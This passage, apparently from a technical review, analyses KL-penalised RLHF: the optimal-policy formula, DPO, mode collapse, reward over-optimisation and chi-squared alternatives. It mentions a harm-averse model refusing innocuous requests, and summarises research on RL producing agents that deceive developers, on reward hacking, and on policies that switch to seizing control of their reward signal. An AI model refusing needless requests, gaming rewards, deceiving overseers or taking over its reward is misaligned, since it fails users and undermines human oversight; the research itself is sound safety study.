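Bai and colleagues also updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, which can partly substitute for the penalty. Their models did better on other skills than the first InstructGPT models, improving on almost all of the team's language benchmarks. The two teams used different models, data and tests, so the difference cannot be attributed to the penalty or the weekly updates, but the improvements show that training on human preferences need not reduce other skills.

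### How much of the recipe had been tested

By the end of 2022, other methods were building on RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using the same RLHF process as Bai and colleagues, and aimed to make it harmless as well. In 2023, Meta used supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF to train the chat versions of Llama 2, whose parameters anyone could download. Touvron, Martin and colleagues introduced these models in *Llama 2* (2023). *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) describes both stages as part of the models' fine-tuning and gives their sizes as 7 to 70 billion parameters.

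The penalty spread partly because later studies adopted it from earlier ones. Stiennon and colleagues cited Jaques and colleagues' dialogue study for it, and Ouyang and colleagues computed it "in the same way as Stiennon et al." Human judgements in both the Stiennon and Ouyang studies supported the claim that optimisation against a reward model needs some limit. Stiennon and colleagues also argued that the penalty prevents a policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, but they did not test this, since they measured the quality of summaries and not the variety among several summaries of the same post.

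Starting reinforcement learning from a supervised model was also common, but the direct evidence for it was limited. Ouyang and colleagues compared starting models trained with one or two passes over the human examples and with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. Only the 10% mixture stood out in human ratings, and the final policies did not seem sensitive to the choice of starting model. All of these models had some supervised training, so the comparison does not show how well reinforcement learning would have worked from an untuned GPT-3. The 2019 summarization experiments come closer to testing this. In them, starting from a supervised model reduced copying but also made the summaries less accurate.

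Practice has since divided, with some developers keeping the penalty and others weakening it or leaving it out.

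## Derivations: which model the penalised objective asks for

Ziegler and colleagues gave a formula for the best policy under the KL penalty in 2019 but did not derive it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave a short proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). The formula describes the model that training would reach with unlimited time and a network able to represent any distribution over texts, so a particular training run may produce a different model.

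### From the objective to its optimum

For a single prompt, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is a sum over all possible texts y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]

The expression π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) gives each text a weight, but these weights do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

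π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the weights in the second formula with Z · π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the starting model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, when π equals π*. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by β KL(π‖π*). Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), which is different from KL(π‖π₀), the divergence in the penalty.

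A real network can't represent every distribution, but the proof by Korbak and colleagues also covers this case. Among the policies a network can represent, the one with the highest penalised reward has the smallest KL(π‖π*).

They also checked that REINFORCE computes the right update without modification. The penalised reward contains log π, so it changes with the policy's parameters, and the gradient of such a reward normally needs an extra term. Here that term is −β times the average of ∇ log π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

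### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The starting model gives A, the worst answer, a much higher probability than B or C.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL from the starting model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
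| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| Optimum at β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1. This gives weights of 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, and dividing them by their sum, 1.346, gives the second row. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises C's to 403 and makes C the most probable of the three. As the penalty weakens, B's probability rises at first, then falls as C's grows.

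A policy that always gives answer C has the highest reward, but at β = 1 it scores worse than the unchanged starting model. Its penalised score is 3 − 4.61 = −1.61, compared with 0.12 for the starting model and 0.30 for the optimum.

When β = 0, the KL penalty is zero, so the optimal model puts all its probability on C, the answer with the highest reward. If two answers tied for the highest reward, any split of the probability between them would be optimal.

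At any positive β, an answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward, because the reward only multiplies the starting probability. Language models never compute a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1, a text that starts at 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward 4.4 points higher than a text that starts at 0.1 to become equally probable. At β = 0.001 it needs only 0.044 points more, so the optimum under a very weak penalty can give high probability to texts that the starting model would practically never write.

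### The starting model as a prior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives each possibility a probability before an observation. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. The formula for π* has the same structure. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, treats the starting model as the prior and the factor e^(r/β) as the evidence.

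Subtracting the highest reward from every reward leaves π* unchanged and keeps every factor at or below one, so each factor can serve as the probability that an imaginary judge approves the answer. At β = 1, the judge approves answer A with probability 0.05, B with probability 0.14 and C with certainty. The optimum is the distribution of the starting model's approved answers. A program could sample from it without any training, by drawing answers from the starting model and discarding the rejected ones. About one draw in 15 would pass. Halving β is equivalent to requiring two independent approvals. For long texts far too few draws would pass, so reinforcement learning instead trains a network to approximate the same distribution.

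Under this interpretation, the penalty is part of the goal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that reward alone is the wrong objective for a language model, even if the reward is perfect and training explores every possible text, because the optimal model would write only the highest-scoring text. They argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where a single best output might seem sufficient, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable text is often poor.

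They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework at all. They argue that maximising reward without matching a target distribution leads to degenerate text, and that a method called Generative Distributional Control works about as well as RLHF's penalised objective by matching a target without maximising a reward. The experiments they cite only weakly support the first half of this argument. For example, Paulus and colleagues' unreadable summaries came from training on ROUGE, an imperfect reward. Such failures could be due to flaws in the reward rather than the collapse that even a perfect reward would cause.

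The Bayesian interpretation also leaves β unexplained. Turning a reward into evidence by taking e^(r/β) is a convention, and Korbak and colleagues say β has no clear meaning. They point out that a developer who chooses the target distribution directly can set requirements that no score for a single text can express, such as that half of all generated texts mention women. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their account helps little in choosing training settings and does not explain why reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence in Bai and colleagues' runs.

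How useful the prior is depends on the task. It helps with grammar and style, where the starting model's habits are evidence of what good text looks like, but not with a math problem for which the model prefers a common wrong answer. At β = 1, the optimum in the example still gives the worst answer two times out of three.

### An argument about safety

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds a safety argument on the Bayesian result. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of the texts that the world might produce, and a prompt as a condition. The model predicts what would follow if that condition held. Hubinger and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning could turn the predictor into an agent that pursues high reward and perhaps deceives its developers to get it. Developers can try to make a predictor safe by choosing its conditions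 carefully, but this gives no assurance with an agent, which may keep pursuing its own objective under any condition.

The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is that RLHF produces a predictor with a built-in condition rather than an agent. They consider it plausible but uncertain. The formula for π* supports it, because the optimum is the starting model conditioned on the evidence in the reward. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if trained models behave as the formula predicts, a KL penalty is an effective way to make the hypothesis true. Without a penalty, the update is infinitely strong, as if the reward were absolute truth.

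They use the same reasoning to recommend two kinds of reward. If people estimate the probability p that a text has some desired property, and the reward is log p, then at β = 1 the evidence factor is exactly p, and the optimum is the starting model conditioned on the property. Where this is impractical, they suggest a bounded reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no text can become more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as it was under the starting model.

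Hubinger and colleagues' main caveat is that the proof describes a limit, so it only suggests what happens in practice. They point to mode collapse, in which a model finds one way of earning high reward and stops producing others that may be equally good. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocuous requests. They see mode collapse as a departure from the Bayesian optimum and warn that there may be other, more harmful departures.

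Even if training produces a conditioned predictor, the reward may not determine the condition. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The formula also specifies only the probabilities of texts, whereas the hypothesis is about how the network computes them. Two networks could give the same probabilities on every training prompt and behave differently on others.

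### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π* can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible text, but Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference to predict which answer people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train the policy on human comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, puts the trained policy π in the place of π* and minimises

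loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_chosen|x)/π₀(y_chosen|x)) − β log(π(y_rejected|x)/π₀(y_rejected|x)))

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π/π₀) as the score. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the optimum makes C 14.9 times as probable as it was at the start and B 2.02 times as probable. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2, which is also the difference between the rewards.

DPO never computes a KL divergence, since the penalty enters its loss through β and the starting model's probabilities. If β were zero, the loss would be 0.69 for every policy, so the model would learn nothing rather than train without a penalty.

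Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer in every recorded pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

log π₀(y_chosen) − log π₀(y_rejected) > −(r(y_chosen) − r(y_rejected))/β

In the example, the left side for C against A is log(0.01/0.90) = −4.50. At β = 1 the right side is −3, so the condition fails, and A still has a higher probability than C at the optimum. At β = 0.5 the right side is −6 and the condition holds.

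Yang and colleagues show that where it fails, DPO can lower its loss while the policy still gives the rejected answer more often than the preferred one. Going from the starting model to the optimum at β = 1 reduces the loss on a recorded win for C over A from 0.69 to 0.05. At that optimum, the updates from this pair are very small, yet the policy still gives answer A 4.5 times as often as C. Yang and colleagues propose a modified method with a constraint that favours the preferred answer in absolute terms.

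The substitution behind DPO does not depend on their condition. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose C over A 95% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, DPO's loss is then lowest when the log ratio of C to A is −1.50, the same value as at the RLHF optimum. So the condition is a useful test of whether the shared target agrees with people's choices, but its failure alone doesn't give the two methods different targets.

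With limited data, DPO can produce a different model from the one the penalised objective defines. If the dataset contains only one comparison, in which C beat A, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy raises C's probability relative to A's, and it never reaches a minimum. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the rewards implied by DPO grew towards infinity, and even preferred answers often ended up with almost no probability.

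### When the optimum itself lacks diversity

Korbak, Perez and Buckley credited the penalty with preserving the variety of the starting model's texts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formalises this claim. If the starting model gives every answer a positive probability, so does π*, and the paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto one or a few answers. But some of those probabilities can be negligible. At β = 0.1, the optimum in the three-answer example gives B a probability of about 2 in 100 million.

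GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply a stricter standard, under which every high-reward answer should have a high probability. They compare two answers under the optimum, where Z again cancels:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the starting model gives two answers the same probability, their relative probability under the optimal model depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher is e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. The optimal model therefore almost never gives the second answer, even if it is nearly as good.

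Verifiable rewards often give every correct answer the same score. The reward difference between two correct answers is then zero, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the starting model at every value of β. If the starting model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, although it gives wrong answers less often.

If the answer with the higher reward has the lower starting probability, exactly one value of β makes the two answers equally likely. For A and C in the example, it is 3/ln 90, or 0.67. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two groups of good ones, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The group with the higher reward was less probable at the start. The formula predicted that the policy's preference would switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15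 and 0.10.

They conclude that a policy with little diversity can be the correct solution to the problem developers set. This changes the interpretation of mode collapse in Hubinger and colleagues' argument, because some loss of variety may show that training is approaching the Bayesian optimum rather than departing from it.

Changing the direction of the KL divergence is a common proposal for restoring diversity, because reverse KL is said to settle on one peak of a distribution and forward KL to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this holds when the model is too simple to fit its target, as when a single bell curve has to represent two separate peaks. A flexible model can match the target in either direction. A forward KL penalty changes the formula for the optimum, but answers with equal rewards still keep the probability ratio they had under the starting model.

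Their own remedy changes the rewards. It picks a threshold for a good answer, and takes the good answer that the starting model finds most probable as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives

r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The bonus for a rare answer exactly cancels its low starting probability, so all good answers are equally likely under the optimal model. The remaining answers keep their original rewards.

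GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs, across a range of β values. In most of these runs the number was 1, which was more probable under the starting model. With the modified reward, the model wrote the two numbers about equally often in many runs and still learned the format.

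The modified reward helped, but the formula does not fully explain the collapse in the ordinary runs. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps their starting ratio, and a run that ended with only the less probable number had moved away from it. Chance may have contributed, since a number that happens to appear more often in early samples gets reinforced more often.

The results were less clear for a chat model answering creative questions. The modified reward raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14, but each average had a standard error of about 0.24, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly.

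*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the average-reward objective itself and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The penalty's role as a counterweight fits the formula for π*, because for a given reward a larger β always keeps the optimum closer to the starting model. A KL penalty therefore preserves more of the original variety than no penalty, but commonly used coefficients can be far too small to preserve much of it. A stronger penalty also keeps more of the bad answers, as the 0.67 for answer A at β = 1 illustrates.

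### What the optimum leaves open about a trained model

At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's relative probability at the optimum by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Training runs stop long before they produce differences of that size. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment test, PPO was still clearly short of the estimated optimum after 2 million episodes. A policy that stops early may keep variety that the optimum lacks, so the number of updates can matter as much as β.

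The policy also has to sample an answer before the reward can reinforce it. In the three-answer example, C starts with probability 0.01, so 92% of groups of eight samples contain no C. For a text that starts with probability 10⁻²⁰, no realistic number of samples would be enough. With a weak penalty, the optimal policy might put almost all its probability on such texts, while the trained policy settles on the best of the texts it has sampled.

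The derivation treats each prompt separately, but one network answers all of them with the same parameters. The formula therefore doesn't rule out the losses on reading comprehension that Ouyang and colleagues measured in models trained with the penalty.

The formula also takes the reward as given. If a reward model overrates a text by one point, then at β = 0.02 the error multiplies that text's odds under the optimal model by e⁵⁰, the same factor as a real one-point improvement.

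## Proofs of when the penalty fails to contain a wrong reward

Whether a KL penalty limits the loss of true reward depends on how the proxy reward errs. Let a text's error be its proxy reward minus its true reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality that links the error to the divergence. For every positive number λ,

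average error under π ≤ (1/λ) · (KL(π‖π₀) + log E₀[e^(λ · error)])

where E₀ is the average over texts from the starting model. Suppose that the errors on those texts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one point. The best choice of λ then turns the right-hand side into √(2 · KL). A policy 2 nats from the starting model can gain at most 2 points from errors, and a policy 50 nats away at most 10.

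The inequality is useless if the average on the right is infinite for every λ. This happens when the errors have a heavy tail, which means the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

### A small divergence and an enormous mistaken reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward on the starting model's texts has a heavy upper tail and a finite average, some policy can exceed any target for average proxy reward, however high, within any KL limit, however small. They assume that the reward depends only on the finished text.

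The proof constructs this policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of all texts scoring above t to c/t. Since each of these texts scores more than t, together they add at least about c points to the average. As t grows, the policy produces them less often, and the divergence shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose that the starting model writes a text that the proxy overrates by more than t points with probability 1/t³. A policy can gain at least 10 points of average proxy reward in any of these ways:

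| Error t | Probability under the starting model | Probability under the policy | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for cases where the proxy reward is enormous but the true reward is no higher than before training. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A larger β does not help, because the policy can always move to rarer texts with larger errors. The closed-form optimum does not exist in this case, because its normalising sum Z is infinite at every β.

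With normally distributed errors, the same 10 points would cost at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for light tails. If the error is independent of the true reward, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without bound. The reason is that the factor e^(r/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so the optimum favours good texts exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward. If both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 1 gains one point of true reward and one of error for one nat. At β = 0.5, it gains two points of each for four nats. (Errors that fall off only exponentially count as light-tailed too, but they make Z infinite once β is small enough, so the result needs somewhat lighter tails.)

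This result predicts no over-optimisation, yet Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse as the penalty weakened. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors that depend on true quality. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on texts within one point of average quality, and it makes no errors on other texts. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from overrated mediocre texts. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to where it started.

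### Whether real errors have heavy tails, and whether training finds them

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

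A sample of this size cannot reveal errors that occur once in a billion texts, so they also ran a search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored only about 2.2 and had a log probability of −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Keeping only Llama's highest-scoring texts would gain far more at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, the evidence is against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models. Other reward models may have heavier tails, and some tasks may have naturally heavy-tailed rewards, such as trading profits.

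Training may not find a bad policy even where one exists. In the example above, a run that samples 2 million texts from the starting model, the number Ziegler and colleagues used, has about a 0.2% chance of including a one-in-a-billion text. But it would probably include a one-in-a-million text, whose error is still 100 points. Rarity also gives less protection as the policy changes, because each update can make stranger texts more likely in the next batch. Without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policy ended up repeating strings that GPT-2 would almost never have written.

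Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary penalised training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to settle on a nearly unchanged policy. They are more worried about a cap on the KL divergence or a controller that holds it at a target. Under a cap, a policy can make its exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by moving its ordinary answers back towards the starting model. When the exploits already supply most of the reward, making the ordinary answers worse loses less of it. They support this with an informal model, not a training run.

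The proposed remedy is a reward with an upper limit, or at least a light tail. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 already has an upper limit. Capping other rewards can introduce a new error if extreme values matter. For example, if a trading program's rewards are capped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

### The chi-squared divergence

An upper limit on the reward removes only the extreme case. Suppose the starting model produces a particular kind of text once in 22,000 samples. A policy that writes only that kind of text has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the starting model. The reward model could be wrong about every text of that kind even if it is right about all others.

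The chi-squared divergence charges much more for such a policy. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − 1, with y drawn from π

For the policy that writes only the rare kind of text, it is about 22,000. For the three policies in the table above, it is about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so it rises while the KL divergence falls. It also gives a direct bound on the errors:

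average size of error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root mean square error under π₀)

If the root mean square error on the starting model's texts is 0.1 points, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 3 has an average error of at most 0.2 points. The bound requires a finite mean square error, so a penalty on this divergence also fails when the error has sufficiently heavy tails.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a version of this bound for training on a fixed set of n human comparisons between the starting model's texts. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards lie in a known range, and that the network can represent the optimum. Their method, χPO, changes DPO by clipping extreme values and replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), which amounts to penalising both the chi-squared and KL divergences. They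 prove that, for any chosen rival policy and a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward is below the rival's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus the rival's chi-squared divergence from the starting model. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose texts the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the policy that the data cover worst.

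The proof uses the chi-squared penalty to account for uncertainty in the reward model. The reward model may overrate the trained policy by an amount that grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence, while the penalty grows with the divergence itself. Once the divergence is large enough, the penalty exceeds any possible error, so overrated texts can cause only a small loss.

An example with four answers shows how different the two penalties can be. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The true and mistaken rewards then fit the data equally well, so training may produce the mistaken one. The last two columns give the optimal policies for the mistaken reward at β = 0.05.

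| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Mistaken reward | KL penalty | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Common, bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare, good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare, bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The average true reward starts at 0.25. It falls to 0.02 with the KL penalty and rises to 0.50 with χPO. A stronger KL penalty would have prevented most of the damage here, since the average is 0.47 at β = 0.15. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of β works for the KL penalty.

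χPO's caution has a cost. If rewards range from 0 to 1, its optimum can raise a text's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/β at most, compared with e^(1/β) under the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the limits are about 21 and 485 million. The lower limit also applies to rare texts that deserve their high reward, so it makes less sense where the reward is reliable.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, a common setting for DPO, the win rates against a baseline were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the noise. After four passes, they were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With β reduced to 0.005 and one pass, χPO won 50.6% and DPO won 14.7%. In this test, χPO tolerated poor settings better than DPO did, but it improved little on a well-tuned DPO.

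### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the chi-squared divergence for rewards from any source. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the starting policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the starting policy's level. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

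gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and moving the policy can raise its average by at most √χ² times that amount. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward. With ρ = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 could come entirely from the remainder, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain.

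Their remedy is to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The unchanged policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so the optimum cannot be worse than the starting policy, although it may be no better. Setting the multiple requires estimating ρ, which requires some measurement of the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour.

The usual KL penalty compares the trained and starting policies' action probabilities in each situation. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend instead comparing how often the two policies encounter each situation and take each action there, a distribution called the occupancy measure. In their diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities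 alone can guarantee the true reward in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, but they can differ for a model that uses tools or holds long conversations.

The RLHF test used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so almost all of the benefit came from using either penalty. In the diabetes simulation, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. With either divergence, penalizing differences in actions left the score slightly below the starting policy's −72.6 (in thousands). Penalizing differences in occupancy,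 which counts situations and actions together, raised the score to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared.

### When the starting model only imitates a trusted agent

These bounds all measure distance from the starting model, so they protect the true reward only if staying near that model is safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a starting model that has learned to predict what trusted people do. Suppose these people never take a certain harmful action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it cannot rule it out. The KL divergence from the people to the model is 0.001 nats. If a policy is identical to the model, the divergence from the policy to the model is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the people is infinite because the policy sometimes does what they never do. Likelihood training makes the divergence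 from the people to the model small, but it does not control the divergence from the policy to the people.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that combines every computable explanation of people's behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight and updating the weights on the evidence. Any of these programs can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximising reward once some specified new event occurs. The altered program makes the same predictions as the original until the event, so past data can't lower its weight relative to the original. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the altered programs keep at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the originals. A policy that switches to near-optimal reward-seeking after the event then has a KL divergence of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, from the predictor, however well the people behaved.

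More training data helps very little. It rules out only events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem is most worrying if, as Cohen and colleagues further assume, near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal.

No real language model is this ideal predictor, and the theorem does not establish that training would find the switching policy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. Mixtral did not give simple behaviours very low probability, and the trained policy exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm one step of their argument,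 that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. As a remedy, they propose a different kind of imitator, which asks for help when uncertain instead of giving every possible action some probability. It has useful formal guarantees, but they could not test it because computing it exactly is infeasible.

### Changing the reward instead of restricting the policy

A KL penalty limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward. Within that limit, the policy still gains by writing texts that the reward overrates. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to penalties and similar restraints, and argue that these methods can also suppress real improvements. They propose changing the training reward to account for its possible errors.

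For each prompt, they consider every reward function that differs from the proxy by at most δ in total across all possible answers. Standard robust optimisation would choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over this set, which they find too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy's reward falls below that of the best policy for the same reward function. If three answers have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the solution at δ = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At δ = 0.1, it gives the first answer all the probability, and as δ grows, it approaches equal probabilities for all answers.

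This solution does not include the starting model, so a very large δ spreads probability over every possible string, including gibberish, whereas a very large KL penalty returns the policy to fluent text. The protection also requires δ to be large enough to cover the proxy's errors. In practice, the algorithm adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards and has no KL term in its objective, but it increases δ as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grows. This rule is motivated by the inequality at the start of this section, with the inequality's second term treated as a constant, so it is not justified for heavy-tailed errors.

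In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the new method peaked at 1.43 on a separate reward that stood in for true quality, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. These are the best points of each run, and a developer without access to the true reward would not know when to stop training to reach them.

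## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Wang and colleagues could find the best point of each run because they had a separate reward to stand in for true quality. Many experiments get such a reward by replacing people with a large reward model. This "gold" model picks the better text from each pair, a smaller proxy model learns to predict its choices, and the policy trains against the proxy alone. The researchers also score the policy's texts with the gold model, so they can see when the gold score stops rising with the proxy score. Ziegler and colleagues' artificial sentiment labeler was an early example. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the proxy is smaller than the gold model to imitate the real problem, in which a reward model has to approximate something as complex as human judgement.

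Human labels are too expensive for measurements this detailed. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. A curve with 20 such points takes 50,000, and each reward model being compared requires its own curve. A gold model produces these labels automatically.

### How far a policy can optimise a proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study as the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on example answers from humans. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the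 starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

Optimising against the proxies, whether with PPO or best-of-N sampling, first raised the average gold score and then lowered it. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a gold score of −0.34.

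With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the average gold scores:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α describes the gain per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The fitted β is not the penalty coefficient, and most of the runs had no KL penalty.

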